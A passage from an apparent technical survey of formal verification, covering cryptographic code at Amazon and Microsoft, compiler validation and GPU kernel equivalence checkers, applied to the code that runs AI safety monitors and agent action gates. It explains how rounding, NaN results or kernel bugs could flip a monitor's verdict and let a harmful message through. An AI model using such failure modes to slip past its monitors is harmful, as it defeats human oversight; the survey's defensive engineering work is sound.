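A solver can prove this identity for all 2^64 values of x when given the identity alone, but fails to find it among the many rotations and XORs in the full term for SHA-384. The engineers therefore supplied the identity as a rewrite rule. The solver proved the rule, and SAW used it to restore the name S0 wherever the pattern occurred. The solver could then treat S0 as an uninterpreted function.

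The SHA-384 proof uses about 30 of these rules. One has 51 variables because SAW's own simplifications had already broken up the expression the engineers wanted to match. Even a correct rule can make a provable claim unprovable if the surrounding code depends on details the rule hides. Boston and colleagues describe choosing the rules as one of the main intellectual challenges of the work.

The project took about nine person-months over half a year, including improvements to SAW. The core team was four engineers with years of practice. The proof scripts come to 1,286 lines. Amazon reruns the proofs automatically as the library changes, and each run takes about half an hour.

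Boston and colleagues report no bug in the code they verified, which isn't surprising because people had tested and audited it for more than a decade. Amazon therefore gained assurance from the work rather than bug fixes. The proofs cover only fixed input sizes. The team picked sizes that exercise every branch and inspected the loops by hand to rule out errors at other sizes, which is a sensible precaution but doesn't prove the code correct at those sizes.

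The proofs also don't cover all of AWS-LC. *Formal Verification of Cryptographic Software at AWS* (Chapman, Petcher and colleagues, 2024) limits the goal of full correctness to the most widely used algorithms, parameters and key lengths. Amazon uses SAW to verify the C and x86 code from BoringSSL, and an in-house tool with several SMT solvers and Lean to verify Arm assembly. It wrote a new library for the arithmetic underlying elliptic-curve and RSA cryptography.

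### s2n-bignum: proofs about machine code

The new library, s2n-bignum, does arithmetic on whole numbers far too long for one register. Its programmers write it directly in assembly for Arm and x86 processors. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) reports that the library has 615 routines, and that Amazon has proved 1,013 properties of them in the proof assistant HOL Light. The proofs run to 860,000 lines. They concern the exact bytes the processor executes, so they do not depend on a compiler.

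*Adoption of High-Assurance and Highly Performant Cryptographic Algorithms at AWS* (Kostic, Becker and colleagues, 2024), a talk at the Real World Crypto conference, describes the library's effect on x25519, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and Ed25519, which signs messages. AWS-LC already had verified arithmetic from Fiat Crypto, a system that generates C code together with a proof, but Amazon replaced it for speed. On Graviton 2, one of Amazon's own Arm processors, the new assembly improved performance by an average of 153%.

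Much of that gain depends on the exact processor. Code optimised for the later Graviton 3 runs 51% slower on Graviton 2 than Graviton 2's own version, and Graviton 2's code runs 39% slower on Graviton 3 than Graviton 3's own version. Amazon keeps a version for each processor, so it has to prove several sets of optimised code against one specification. The whole job, including writing and integrating the code, took one person-year.

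Kostic and colleagues justified this effort by considering a bug in a rarely used path of the code. Amazon handles 50 million requests a second over TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, so customers would notice even a very low error rate. If each request ran x25519 once and the code failed once in a billion runs, a connection would fail about every 20 seconds. A test campaign of a trillion runs would cover less than six hours of production traffic.

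### Proving a tuned routine equal to a plain one

The fastest routines are often too complicated to prove correct directly. For some operations, Amazon keeps two versions, a plain one that is easy to verify and a fast one for production. It proves that the plain version matches its mathematical specification, then proves that the two versions are equivalent.

Programs such as SLOTHY do part of the optimising. SLOTHY is a *superoptimiser*, a program that searches for the best version of a piece of code instead of applying a fixed list of improvements. It uses a constraint solver and a model of the processor to find the fastest order for the instructions. The equivalence proof covers SLOTHY's output, so nobody has to trust SLOTHY itself.

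Mazzucato and colleagues built a relational logic for these proofs. It works as follows.

Two relations between machine states define what it means for two versions of a program to do "the same" thing. A machine state consists of the registers, the memory and a few flags. The input relation requires both versions to start with the same numbers in the input registers and input memory. It must not require all of memory to match, because memory also holds the programs, and then a program could only be equivalent to itself. The output relation compares the results and ignores values left in scratch registers.

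The claim is that whenever the plain and fast versions start in related states, their states are related again after the plain version has run exactly n instructions and the fast one exactly m. Each version may change only the registers and memory on a declared list. The counts must be exact because machine code can jump back to a line it has already passed. For example, a loop that counts from 0 to 3 reaches its comparison line once with the counter at 2 and once with it at 3. "The counter is eventually 2 at this line" and "the counter is eventually 3 at this line" are both true, but a logic that simply joined them would allow the conclusion that the counter is 2 and 3 at once. Requiring each claim to specify its step prevents this contradiction.

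Where the two versions have identical instructions, the prover executes both symbolically in step. It gives each shared result a new name so that the formulas do not grow exponentially.

**Run the changed stretches separately.** Some Arm processors have a single pipeline for 64-bit multiplication, and instructions queue up for it. An optimiser can move some of the work to the vector unit, for instance by splitting each number into 32-bit halves. If a = 2^32·a1 + a0 and b = 2^32·b1 + b0, then

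a × b = 2^64·a1b1 + 2^32·(a1b0 + a0b1) + a0b0.

The prover runs each version's stretch of code separately and then has to show that the results are equal. Engineers can prove an equation like this once and let the prover apply it wherever the same replacement occurs.

The prover has to match up instructions that SLOTHY has moved. Suppose the plain version computes p = a × b, q = p + c, r = d × e and s = r + f, in that order. SLOTHY may move r ahead of q so that the second multiplication can start while the first is still running. The prover executes the plain version and records every result. It then goes through the fast version, using a list of each instruction's position in the plain version (here 1, 3, 2, 4), and shows that each instruction produces the result recorded for that position.

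Proofs about two consecutive stretches of code can be combined if the relation at the end of the first implies the relation at the start of the second. Optimisations can also be chained, because if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. A final theorem shows that if the plain version is correct and the fast one is equivalent to it, the fast one is correct too, so the number theory doesn't have to be redone for the fast version.

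The hardest case was Montgomery reduction, a way to compute remainders of very large numbers without ordinary division. Its plain version has one loop inside another. The engineers stored the results of repeated calculations, switched to vector instructions, made each pass of the inner loop start before the previous one had finished, and used SLOTHY to reorder the resulting code. They proved equivalence after each stage and chained the proofs.

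Mazzucato and colleagues proved 15 pairs of routines equivalent, with 19,000 lines of proof. For three standard elliptic curves, the optimisations raised the throughput of basic arithmetic by up to 38% and of operations on curve points by up to 23%. Fifteen pairs is a small share of 615 routines, but speed matters a great deal in the routines they proved.

The same logic can prove a form of noninterference: two runs with different secrets access the same memory addresses and take the same branches. This rules out the main ways an attacker could learn something about a secret key by measuring how long a routine takes. For a routine of 1,033 instructions, the correctness proof takes 2,303 lines, and a combined proof of both properties takes 2,633, about 14% more.

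### Microsoft's SymCrypt

SymCrypt is the main cryptographic library of Windows and Azure Linux. Microsoft is gradually moving it from C to Rust, a language whose compiler tracks which part of a program may change each piece of memory. Aeneas, a tool by Ho, Fournet and colleagues, uses this tracking to translate each Rust function into a Lean function that takes and returns values, with no memory to reason about (*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, draft report, September 2026). AI agents then write most of the proofs, and Lean checks them.

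The specifications follow the published standards line by line, even keeping loops that a mathematician would simplify away, so that a reviewer can compare the two directly. They take 2,827 lines, for 16,680 lines of Rust. The whole Lean development has 237,160 lines, about 14 for each line of Rust. Much of the Rust is not in use. The components that Ho and colleagues do not label experimental (SHA-3, ML-KEM and AES-GCM) total 7,284 lines, and some of those are trial variants too.

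The proofs exposed three notable bugs. The first was in SymCrypt's code for SHAKE, a relative of SHA-3 that can produce output of any length over several calls. The code writes single bytes until it reaches a multiple of eight, then whole blocks of eight, then the remaining bytes. The middle phase always wrote to the start of the caller's buffer. If a program asks for 5 bytes and then 20 more, the second call should write 3 bytes, then 16, then 1. Instead, the 16 bytes overwrote the first 3, and three positions near the end kept their old contents.

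This bug cannot appear when a program takes all its output in one call, which is the only case that the SHA-3 standard describes. To specify the other cases, Ho and colleagues added a record of all bytes read and written so far, which exists only in the proof, and required the whole record to match the standard. The proof then failed on the faulty path. Implementations of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two recent cryptography standards designed to resist quantum computers, take SHAKE output in several calls, so they could have received wrong bytes.

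The second bug was in an ML-KEM check that an intermediate number was always below 3329. The attempt to prove this revealed a case in which the number is exactly 3329. The proof succeeded once the check allowed that value.

The third was in FrodoKEM, a more conservative alternative to ML-KEM and one of the experimental components. A function there compares two lists of 16-bit numbers and should return 255 if they are equal and 0 if not. It collected all the differences in one 16-bit number d, subtracted 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, shifted the result right by 8 places instead of 16, and kept the lowest 8 bits. If d was 65,535, the function returned 255 even though the lists differed. FrodoKEM relies on this comparison to reject altered messages, so the error meant that FrodoKEM's output could depend on a secret even when the comparison should have failed.

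None of these three bugs is an error in shipped code that only a proof could find, so they are weaker evidence for proofs than they may seem. SymCrypt's developers found the SHAKE bug independently by differential testing, and outside auditors found the ML-KEM bug. A few random tests of the faulty FrodoKEM function alone would have caught its error, since it returns a wrong answer for more than 99% of pairs of different 16-bit numbers.

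The proofs also let the team make simplifications that testing can't show to be safe. Programmers often add a precautionary step because they aren't sure how large a number can get. In ML-KEM, Ho and colleagues proved tighter bounds and removed reductions that had no effect, along with loops that never needed a second pass. In FrodoKEM, they removed several intermediate clean-up steps.

Proving that ML-KEM's sampling loop always ends required an unusual argument. The loop fills a list of 256 numbers by drawing pseudo-random 12-bit candidates from SHAKE and keeping those below 3329. About four in five qualify, but nothing obvious rules out an endless run of rejections. The proof uses the fact that SHAKE's core step is a permutation of its possible states, so repeating it must eventually lead back to the starting state. That state contains 43 groups of three zero bytes, and each group yields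 two zeros, which qualify. After three passes through the cycle, these zeros alone would supply 258 numbers, enough to fill the list. The proof gives no useful limit on how long the loop takes, because the cycle may be astronomically long.

The verified Rust is competitive with SymCrypt's C code, though not always faster. In tests by Ho and colleagues on one Intel processor, the Rust version of SHA-3 was 8% faster than the C version, and the main ML-KEM operations were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. The experimental 256-bit SHA-2 was about 40% slower, because the C version uses hand-tuned vector instructions.

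Ho and colleagues also describe Apple's work on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which resembles Amazon's two-version method. Apple proved portable C code correct and then proved its Arm assembly equivalent to the C code it replaces. SAW could not handle messages of arbitrary length in ML-DSA, so Apple tested that part thoroughly instead.

### Compilers: seL4 and arm-tv

Most software reaches the processor through a compiler, where translation validation has a longer history. In 2013 Sewell, Myreen and Klein applied it to seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose C code already had a correctness proof. They showed that the machine code from an ordinary version of the GCC compiler refined about 9,500 lines of that C, and they could handle most of the kernel even at GCC's second optimisation level. They left out the kernel's hand-written assembly. Mazzucato and colleagues note that an earlier technique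 for turning machine code into logical functions was important to this result.

That project checked one program, whereas Arm-tv looks for errors in a compiler. *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend* (Berger, Briles and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, which checks the part of LLVM that produces code for 64-bit Arm processors, including the operating systems of billions of phones. After the backend compiles a function, Arm-tv translates the resulting assembly back into LLVM's internal language and uses an extended version of Alive2 to check that the result refines the original.

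Between April 2022 and July 2025, the team found 45 miscompilation bugs that nobody had reported before, and LLVM's developers have fixed 39 of them. Some were simple. One function computed

(x OR 65536) AND 1520220788

and the compiled code lost the second constant, so that it returned x unchanged. For x = 1 it gave 1 instead of 0. Another bug was more dangerous. The source replaced one byte in a group of 16, at a position that the program computed. The compiled code wrote to that position without checking that it was below 16, so a larger number would have overwritten unrelated memory. LLVM's rules allow a useless result in that case, but not damage elsewhere. The corrected code keeps only the last four bits of the position.

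Most of these bugs appeared in odd test cases generated at random by programs called *fuzzers*. Arm-tv found none in SPEC CPU 2017, a standard collection of real programs, which suggests such errors are rare in ordinary code. But 40% of the checks on SPEC functions timed out after ten minutes, compared with 3.1% for the functions in LLVM's own tests, so the evidence is incomplete. Berger and colleagues say they have not yet reached their original goal of a push-button tool that would let makers of safety-critical systems adopt a new version of LLVM with confidence.

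### What the successes share

The proofs went best on short, *pure* functions, which compute a result from their inputs alone and change nothing else. Sigma0 and multiplication are pure, and Aeneas gets a similar effect by translating Rust into functions that don't use memory. The proofs went less well on the SPEC programs. Their functions are larger and reach data through several layers of pointers, which Alive2 and its solver both handle badly.

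Cryptographers also have an exact standard to prove against. Even so, Boston and colleagues think an accidental error is most likely in the specification, and at least two people reviewed every line they wrote. Compiler writers have a less exact standard. One of arm-tv's 45 reports concerned the extension of a true-or-false value. One rule extended it to 32 bits by copying its only bit, while another filled the first eight bits with zeros, and two parts of the same backend followed different readings. The developers had to meet and choose one because no proof could settle the choice, and Berger and colleagues then changed arm-tv as well.

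The code hardly changes, either. SHA-384 will compute the same function in ten years, so Amazon can benefit for a long time from a proof that took nine person-months. The proof's rewrite rules fit one particular piece of assembly, and Boston and colleagues call them the most fragile part of the proof. A blocklist that its owner edits every week would need proofs that still work after each edit.

Finally, each routine has a great many users. Kostic and colleagues judged a person-year "worth it at scale" for code that serves trillions of requests a day. Among safety components, a text normaliser or tokeniser that many companies share comes closest to these conditions. A filter that one company writes for one product may be as short and exact, but its owner would have to justify the same effort with far fewer users.

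## Can the numerical code that runs a learned monitor be proved correct?

The kernels that run a learned monitor are also widely used, since nearly all large language models rely on the same few dozen operations, such as matrix multiplication, attention and normalisation. Each operation has an exact formula, so a proof can show that the code applies the monitor's weights correctly, whether or not the weights are good.

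Unlike SHA-384, this code keeps changing. Vu and Tan (2026) point out in *RACER* that programmers rewrite the same operations for every new GPU generation, number format and programming language. They normally check a rewrite by differential testing against a trusted version, usually the machine-learning library PyTorch's, and allow small differences for rounding. Spending nine person-months to prove each rewrite correct is impractical, so researchers have built checkers that need little human help. These are good at finding wrong formulas, but the main ones ignore rounding.

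### Racer: one formula for each output cell

A GPU kernel is a function that thousands of threads run at once, each on its own part of the data. The threads are grouped into blocks, and those in the same block can share a small memory and wait for one another at a *barrier*. The data come in *tensors*, tables of numbers with any number of dimensions.

Vu and Tan's tool Racer takes a reference kernel, a second kernel to check against it, the exact size of each tensor and the number of threads. It compiles both kernels to PTX, the lowest-level instruction set that NVIDIA documents, so the two can be written in different programming languages. It then fills the input tensors with variables and runs every thread symbolically, treating each floating-point instruction as the matching operation on real numbers. This produces an algebraic expression for each cell of the output tensor. For each cell,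 Racer subtracts one kernel's expression from the other's and passes the difference to a computer algebra system. If one kernel computes (x + y)² and the other x² + 2xy + y², the difference simplifies to 0, which proves that the kernels agree on that cell for all real x and y.

Racer returns *Equivalent* only if it has proved every output cell equal. It returns *Inequivalent* if it finds a counterexample, and *Unknown* if it can do neither.

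Variables also stand for the contents of memory that a kernel has reserved but not filled. One kernel in the Triton-distributed library adds partial sums into such a memory cell. The result is s + c, where s is the correct sum and c is the number the cell already held. In tests c is often 0, which makes the result correct.

### A worked counterexample

Vu and Tan illustrate the method with a known bug in how vLLM, a popular program for running language models, computed the *rotary embedding*. This encodes a token's position in the text by rotating pairs of numbers through an angle that depends on the position. For a token with four numbers, x0 to x3, the language model GPT-J pairs neighbours, (x0, x1) and (x2, x3), while GPT-NeoX pairs the first half with the second, (x0, x2) and (x1, x3). vLLM used the GPT-NeoX kernel for GPT-J, so it rotated the wrong pairs.

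Let c and s be the cosine and sine of the first angle. The first output cell should hold c·x0 − s·x1, but in the faulty version it holds c·x0 − s·x2. The difference is

(c·x0 − s·x2) − (c·x0 − s·x1) = s(x1 − x2).

This doesn't simplify to 0, so Racer substitutes exact numbers. With s = 1, x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the difference is 1, so the verdict is Inequivalent. Racer treats c and s as independent variables, so in principle it could return values that no angle produces. Here, a quarter turn gives s = 1, so the counterexample is genuine.

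Both kernels do the same arithmetic and differ only in which addresses they read. A rotation preserves a vector's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), so the wrong output still has the right length. A monitor with this bug would still produce scores, but they would be based on scrambled information about word order.

### Making the check practical

Proving thousands of cells one by one would take too long, so Racer reuses proofs, a technique that Vu and Tan call *shape reduction*. In the product of two 2 × 2 matrices a and b, the first and last cells are

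- a00·b00 + a01·b10
- a10·b01 + a11·b11

Renaming the variables turns the first expression into the second. If the same renaming works for both kernels, a proof for the first cell also covers the last. For one attention kernel, 16 proofs covered 2,048 cells, and checking time fell from 205 seconds to 17.

When a kernel uses several threads, its result may also depend on which one runs first. Racer runs each thread until it reaches a barrier and lets it continue only when the other required threads have arrived. This alone could hide a missing barrier, because Racer might run the thread that writes a value before the thread that reads it. Racer therefore records all reads and writes between barriers and reports any two that conflict. It rejects kernels that coordinate their threads in ways it can't model.

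The algebra system also often gets stuck. Compilers turn a function such as the logarithm into a long series of bit operations, so Racer uses templates to recognise these and restore the original function. If a difference still won't simplify, Racer tries exact numbers, as in the rotary example, and then the SMT solver Z3. Z3 helps when two kernels differ at a single point. For instance, hardshrink should return 0 for inputs up to and including a threshold, but one library returned an input exactly equal to the threshold unchanged.

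### What Racer found

Vu and Tan ran Racer on 2,408 kernels from 41 public code repositories and found 82 bugs in 23 libraries. Of these, 76 were new, and developers or independent contributors have confirmed 41 of the new ones so far. Racer exposed 76 of the 82 automatically. Vu and Tan found the other six by reading the code and the unresolved formulas in cases that remained Unknown.

Six of the bugs are wrong formulas whose errors are smaller than the tolerance in the tests. One kernel stores r = 1/√(v + ε), where v is a variance and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. To recover v it should compute 1/r² − ε, but it adds ε instead and gets v + 2ε. If ε is 0.00001 and v is 1, the result is 1.00002, which looks like rounding error. If v is also 0.00001, the result is three times too large. Comparing the formulas with exact algebra reveals the 2ε difference in both cases,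 because the comparison uses no tolerance.

Vu and Tan also estimated how many of the 82 bugs other methods would catch. Judging each bug rather than running tests, they concluded that an ideal differential tester that tried every possible tensor would catch 47. The rest involve leftover memory, writes outside the output, thread timing or errors below the tolerance. NVIDIA's compute-sanitizer, which checks a running kernel for bad memory accesses, caught 18, and Volta, an earlier equivalence checker, caught nine. The comparison favours Racer because it includes only bugs that Racer helped to find.

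The results for all the kernels were as follows:

| Outcome | Kernels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one proof of equivalence and no sign of a bug | 1,698 | 70.5% |
| Possible bug | 197 | 8.2% |
| Ran out of time without a decision | 14 | 0.6% |
| Refused | 499 | 20.7% |

The table has no separate row for the 23 kernels on which Racer returned an unknown verdict. Vu and Tan count these among the possible bugs until someone has examined them. The refused kernels are a much larger gap. Many read addresses or take branches that depend on the data, or use integer operations that Racer doesn't support.

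Each of the 1,698 proofs also holds only for the tensor sizes in the configuration that Racer ran, so the owner of a monitor would have to pad every message to one of a few fixed lengths (say 512, 2,048 or 8,192 tokens) and get a proof for each length. Some of the references used for comparison were independent implementations and some were simple versions drafted by a language model, but others were just the same kernel in a different configuration. Comparing two configurations of the same kernel can't reveal an error that both share.

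### Volta: a guarantee for a narrower class

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) proves two theorems about the method behind Volta. By the soundness theorem, if the method finds two programs equal, they give the same outputs for all real-valued inputs, whatever order the threads run in. By the completeness theorem, if the method finds them unequal, their outputs differ for some real-valued input.

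This is compatible with Rice's result because the theorems cover only a restricted class of programs, which Driscoll and colleagues call *structured CTAs* (CTA is NVIDIA's term for a block of threads). The number of threads, the tensor sizes, every memory address and the outcome of every branch must be known before the kernel runs, so each thread's work unrolls into a list of instructions without loops or branches. Volta rejects kernels that don't meet these conditions.

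The first of the proof's two main parts shows that the threads produce the same result in any order, unless the program has a data race (threads access the same memory in no fixed order, and at least one writes to it) or a deadlock (threads wait for each other forever). Volta therefore needs to try only one order. The researchers checked this part in Agda, a proof assistant.

The second part deals with exponentials, which attention uses to turn scores into probabilities. The function that does this is called *softmax*. For two scores, a plain kernel computes the first probability as

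e^x0 / (e^x0 + e^x1).

FlashAttention, a much faster way to compute attention, first subtracts the larger score M from both:

e^(x0 − M) / (e^(x0 − M) + e^(x1 − M)).

To compare these, Volta can multiply each numerator by the other denominator. Both products expand to e^(2·x0 − M) + e^(x0 + x1 − M), so their difference is zero. Driscoll and colleagues prove that comparing terms like this always gives the right answer when the exponents are polynomials. Volta checked each of three FlashAttention kernels against a plain version in under three minutes, while Z3 failed to reach an answer on any of them.

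The theorems cover addition, multiplication and exponentials, but Volta also accepts the maximum function and simplifies it with rules that the theorems don't cover. It also compares only the first block of each kernel, on the assumption that the other blocks behave the same way. It would therefore miss a bug that affects only the last block, where the data often run out partway.

Kernels for *top-k*, which select the k largest numbers in a list, fall outside the class because the result of each comparison determines what the code does next. Some language models use top-k to choose which parts of the network process each token, so Volta couldn't cover every kernel in a monitor built on such a model.

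### Proofs about compilers and training plans

Developers often leave the optimisation to a compiler, which rewrites the model's operations before any kernel runs. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proves that individual rewrite rules from XLA, a machine-learning compiler, are correct. The rules have to work for tensors of any size and any number of dimensions, so a rule can pass a check on small cases and still be wrong.

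Arora and colleagues give an example of a rule that holds in one dimension but fails in two. One side of the rule keeps the first half of a tensor along each dimension, while the other keeps every second element. Both sides then set to zero every element whose index is at least 1 in all dimensions, counting from 0. For the list (a, b, c, d), the first side gives (a, b) and then (a, 0), and the second gives (a, c) and then (a, 0). On a 4 × 4 table, each side produces a 2 × 2 result in which only the bottom right cell becomes zero. The top right cell comes from column 1 of the original table on one side and column 2 on the other, so the results can differ.

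TensorRight works out from each rule how many dimensions it has to check. Its developers proved that if a rule holds up to that number of dimensions, it holds for any number. An SMT solver then checks each case for tensors of any size. TensorRight proved 115 of the 175 rules in XLA's algebraic simplifier, 108 of them in under a second. It can't yet express rules that rearrange a tensor's layout. It also proves each rule as restated in its own language, so XLA's C++ code could still contain an error.

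These proofs can make code faster as well as safer. One XLA rule takes a step that adds zeros at the edge of a convolution's input and merges it into the convolution itself. If the convolution spaces its inputs two apart, three added zeros take up six places, so the rule has to multiply the padding by the spacing. XLA's developers had limited the rule, with a comment that in the harder case "we cowardly refuse to think about it". TensorRight proved a general rule of this kind, which removes the restriction.

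TrainVerify is for models trained across many chips. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes it as proving that the plan for dividing the work is mathematically equivalent to a logical specification of the model. For example, if two chips each compute half of a long sum, the plan must add the two halves exactly once. The proof covers the plan but not the kernels on each chip, which need other tools. The paper's own method compares implementations of a model in different software frameworks, which would help when a developer trains a monitor in one framework and runs it in another.

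### One output cell, all inputs

In *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026) observe that a bug may need a very unusual input to appear, but usually affects many output cells when it does. Their tool, Dirigo, therefore picks one output cell, works backwards to find the inputs that can affect it, and uses an SMT solver to check the cell for all possible values of those inputs. It then checks other cells if time allows.

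In one of their examples, a loop should add up 64 numbers but stops one step early and adds only 32. The result then goes through GELU, a function whose output is almost zero for inputs well below zero. In the standard tests, the 32 numbers usually add up to somewhere between −10 and −4, and the full sum is lower still, so both versions return almost exactly 0. Across 400,000 sampled output cells, the largest difference was 0.0005, and the test allows 0.01. But if the partial sum is −1 and the full sum is −2, GELU gives about −0.16 and −0.05, a difference well above that limit. Dirigo's solver can find such an input directly.

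Biberstein and colleagues ran Dirigo on 6,988 AI-written programs that had passed differential testing and found bugs in 600 of them (8.6%). Most were faults such as data races and bad memory accesses, and 226 were wrong calculations. The researchers proved every output cell correct for 1,646 programs. Many others passed only for the cells that Dirigo could check in the time available, and checking every cell of some programs would take years.

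The evidence for the hypothesis is strong but somewhat circular. Of the 226 wrong calculations, 218 showed up in the first cell that Dirigo tried. But a bug confined to a handful of cells is the kind that Dirigo would miss, so it wouldn't appear in these statistics. One bug that Dirigo did find affected about one cell in a thousand and took 1,289 attempts to detect. Checking a few cells is a much better test than trying random inputs, but it doesn't prove that a monitor's code is correct.

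### Equal over the real numbers, different on the chip

Racer, Volta, TensorRight and Dirigo all deliberately treat floating-point numbers as real numbers. Driscoll and colleagues note that optimised kernels almost never match their reference bit for bit, so a checker that required identical bits would reject many good kernels.

Two "equivalent" kernels can therefore give very different results. The format *bf16*, common in machine learning, stores a number in 16 bits and keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. A kernel that adds 512 ones one at a time in bf16 gets stuck at 256, while one that adds them in pairs, then adds the pairs, and so on, gets 512. Over the real numbers, both compute the same sum. Programmers usually avoid this problem by keeping running totals in the 32-bit format *fp32*, where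 adding ones gets stuck only at about 16.8 million. None of these checkers would detect a kernel that failed to do so.

The two softmax formulas show the same problem. If the scores are 100 and 0, e^100 is too large to store in fp32 and becomes infinity, so the plain kernel divides infinity by infinity and gets NaN. FlashAttention, the optimised kernel, subtracts 100 first and correctly gets a probability of almost exactly 1. But a programmer could also remove the subtraction to save time, and the two versions could still be proved equal over the real numbers. As with the two-score filter, the NaN could then let a harmful message past the threshold.

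### Anthropic's top-k incident

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes two faults of this general kind in the code that runs its Claude models on TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. When Claude writes, the code computes a probability for each possible next token and chooses among the most probable ones. In December 2024, Anthropic found that this code sometimes dropped the most probable token when it should have picked it, and engineers added a workaround.

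The cause was a mismatch between number formats. The model computed the probabilities in bf16, but the XLA compiler converted some operations to fp32, because the chip handles fp32 natively. The highest-probability token then differed between steps.

As a simplified example, suppose the top token has a probability of 0.401, and the code keeps only tokens whose probability is at least the maximum. In bf16, 0.401 rounds to about 0.4004. If the compiler computes the maximum in fp32, the maximum stays at 0.401. The code then discards the top token because 0.4004 is less than 0.401.

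A check over the real numbers could not have found this fault. Without rounding, both copies of the probability are the same number, so the checker would have "proved" that the top token always survives. Volta even treats a conversion between number formats as having no effect.

A suitable specification would have to state the number format of each step, or require that the token with the highest stored probability always remains under the actual rounding rules. An SMT solver should be able to prove the second version, since the step consists mainly of conversions and comparisons, with no long sums or products. The proof would have to cover the compiled code, because the compiler introduced the mismatch. Anthropic found that the conversion was expected behaviour under a compiler setting that is on by default, so a translation validator that accepts everything the compiler's rules allow would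 miss the mismatch.

In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second fault. To save time, the code used an approximate top-k operation, which may make mistakes among the least probable tokens but should always find the most probable ones. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chip processes together), the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results.

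A checker that works over the real numbers could in principle detect the second fault, because top-k only compares numbers and the fault can be described without rounding. In practice, the tools above would not have caught it. Volta excludes top-k kernels, Racer cannot handle code whose branches depend on the data, and both analyse NVIDIA instructions, not TPU instructions. TensorRight covers XLA, but only its algebraic rules.

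Equivalence to exact top-k would also be the wrong specification, because even a working approximate version would fail it. Refinement fits better, since the specification could allow any list that includes the most probable token and, say, at least 95% of the true top k. Anthropic avoided the question by switching to exact top-k, which had become fast enough and whose specification is simply the k largest values. The proof would still have to cover each compiled configuration, because the bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after the top-k step, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

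Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not reveal the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers later in its answer from a single bad token. A language-model monitor that answers "safe" or "unsafe" in one token has no later tokens in which to recover, so losing the most probable token can reverse its verdict.

### Scores near the threshold

Small rounding errors can also change a decision even when the code has no bug. Suppose a monitor blocks messages that score above 0.9. Near 0.9, bf16 can represent 0.8984 and 0.9023 but nothing in between. A message with an exact score of 0.9003 should be blocked, but it passes because its score rounds down to 0.8984. After the repair, Anthropic warned its users of a similar effect, in which the corrected code could include or exclude slightly different tokens near a probability cut-off.

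If the monitor scores 10 million messages a day and one in 10,000 falls within 0.002 of the threshold, the verdict could depend on rounding in about 1,000 cases a day. Most of these flips do little harm, since scores of 0.9003 and 0.8997 barely distinguish two messages. They don't help an attacker much either, because anyone who can lower a message's score to 0.9003 can probably lower it a bit further. Errors with no limit on their size, such as a NaN or a lost top token, are much more dangerous. Small flips are mainly a nuisance for audits, because an investigator who reruns a logged message may get a different verdict.

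An *error-bound proof* would separate the harmless cases from the dangerous ones by establishing a number ε such that the computed score is always within ε of the exact score. The owner could then block every message whose computed score is above 0.9 − ε, which would include every message whose exact score is above 0.9. With ε = 0.002, this would block a few extra messages with computed scores between 0.898 and 0.9.

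Useful bounds on rounding error are hard to prove for large networks. When n numbers are added one at a time, the standard worst-case bound on the error is roughly n × u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the largest relative error of one rounding. For 4,096 numbers in fp32, this is about 0.00024 times that sum. If the absolute values add up to 1,000 but the terms nearly cancel to give 1, the error could be as large as 0.24. In bf16 the factor is about 16, so the bound is useless. A monitor also has many layers, and each can magnify the errors of the one before.

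Driscoll and colleagues dismiss such bounds, arguing that the worst cases are huge but occur only on contrived inputs. That is reasonable for ordinary software, but attackers contrive inputs deliberately. They do have less freedom than the bounds allow for, because they choose the text of a message and not the numbers inside the network. Bounds may be more practical for the last few steps, from the network's final numbers to the decision, because these involve far fewer operations.

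*Bitwise-reproducible inference* fixes the number format of each operation and the order of every addition, so that the same message always gets exactly the same score. In ordinary kernels, the order can change with the number of messages the chip is processing together, so one user's score can depend on what other people send. Some kernels also let threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

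Reproducibility makes testing stricter, because any difference from the reference is an error and the tests need no tolerance. The kernel that added ε instead of subtracting it would then fail on ordinary inputs whenever the extra 2ε changed the stored result. Reproducibility doesn't make a score more accurate, though, since a kernel that gets stuck at 256 would get stuck there every time.

It would also make exact proofs much easier. If the fast kernel has to perform the same floating-point operations as the reference in the same order, a checker can treat each operation as an uninterpreted function. It only needs to show that each operation receives the right inputs, and the proof covers rounding, infinities and NaN automatically. The fast kernel could still split the work among threads and move data through faster memory, but it could not regroup a sum, or switch to FlashAttention's version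 of softmax unless the reference used it too. The owner would therefore give up some speed.

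## Can rule-based filters and gates on agents' actions be proved correct?

Rule-based filters and action gates mostly avoid the rounding problem because they compare characters and look up names in lists. Their rules can be exact and their code is often short, so they are good candidates for proof. But a proof can't establish whether the rules forbid the right things or whether an agent can bypass the gate.

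### When two patterns block the same strings

Many filters use *regular expressions*, patterns that each describe a set of strings. For example, a filter might refuse any file path with two dots in a row, because ".." moves up a folder. The plain version of this filter reads the whole path before deciding, while the fast version stops at the first double dot.

To compare them, a tool turns each pattern into a *finite automaton*, a machine that reads one character at a time and remembers only which of a few states it is in. The plain version has four states:

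- 1: no double dot so far, and the last character was not a dot (the starting state)
- 2: no double dot so far, and the last character was a dot
- 3: double dot seen, and the last character was a dot
- 4: double dot seen, and the last character was something else

It blocks the path if it ends in state 3 or 4. The fast version needs only three states. A and B correspond to 1 and 2, and C means "double dot seen, block". The tool runs both automata in step from (1, A) and lists every pair of states that they can reach together:

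| Pair | After a dot | After any other character | Plain version | Fast version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, A) | (2, B) | (1, A) | allows | allows |
| (2, B) | (3, C) | (1, A) | allows | allows |
| (3, C) | (3, C) | (4, C) | blocks | blocks |
| (4, C) | (3, C) | (4, C) | blocks | blocks |

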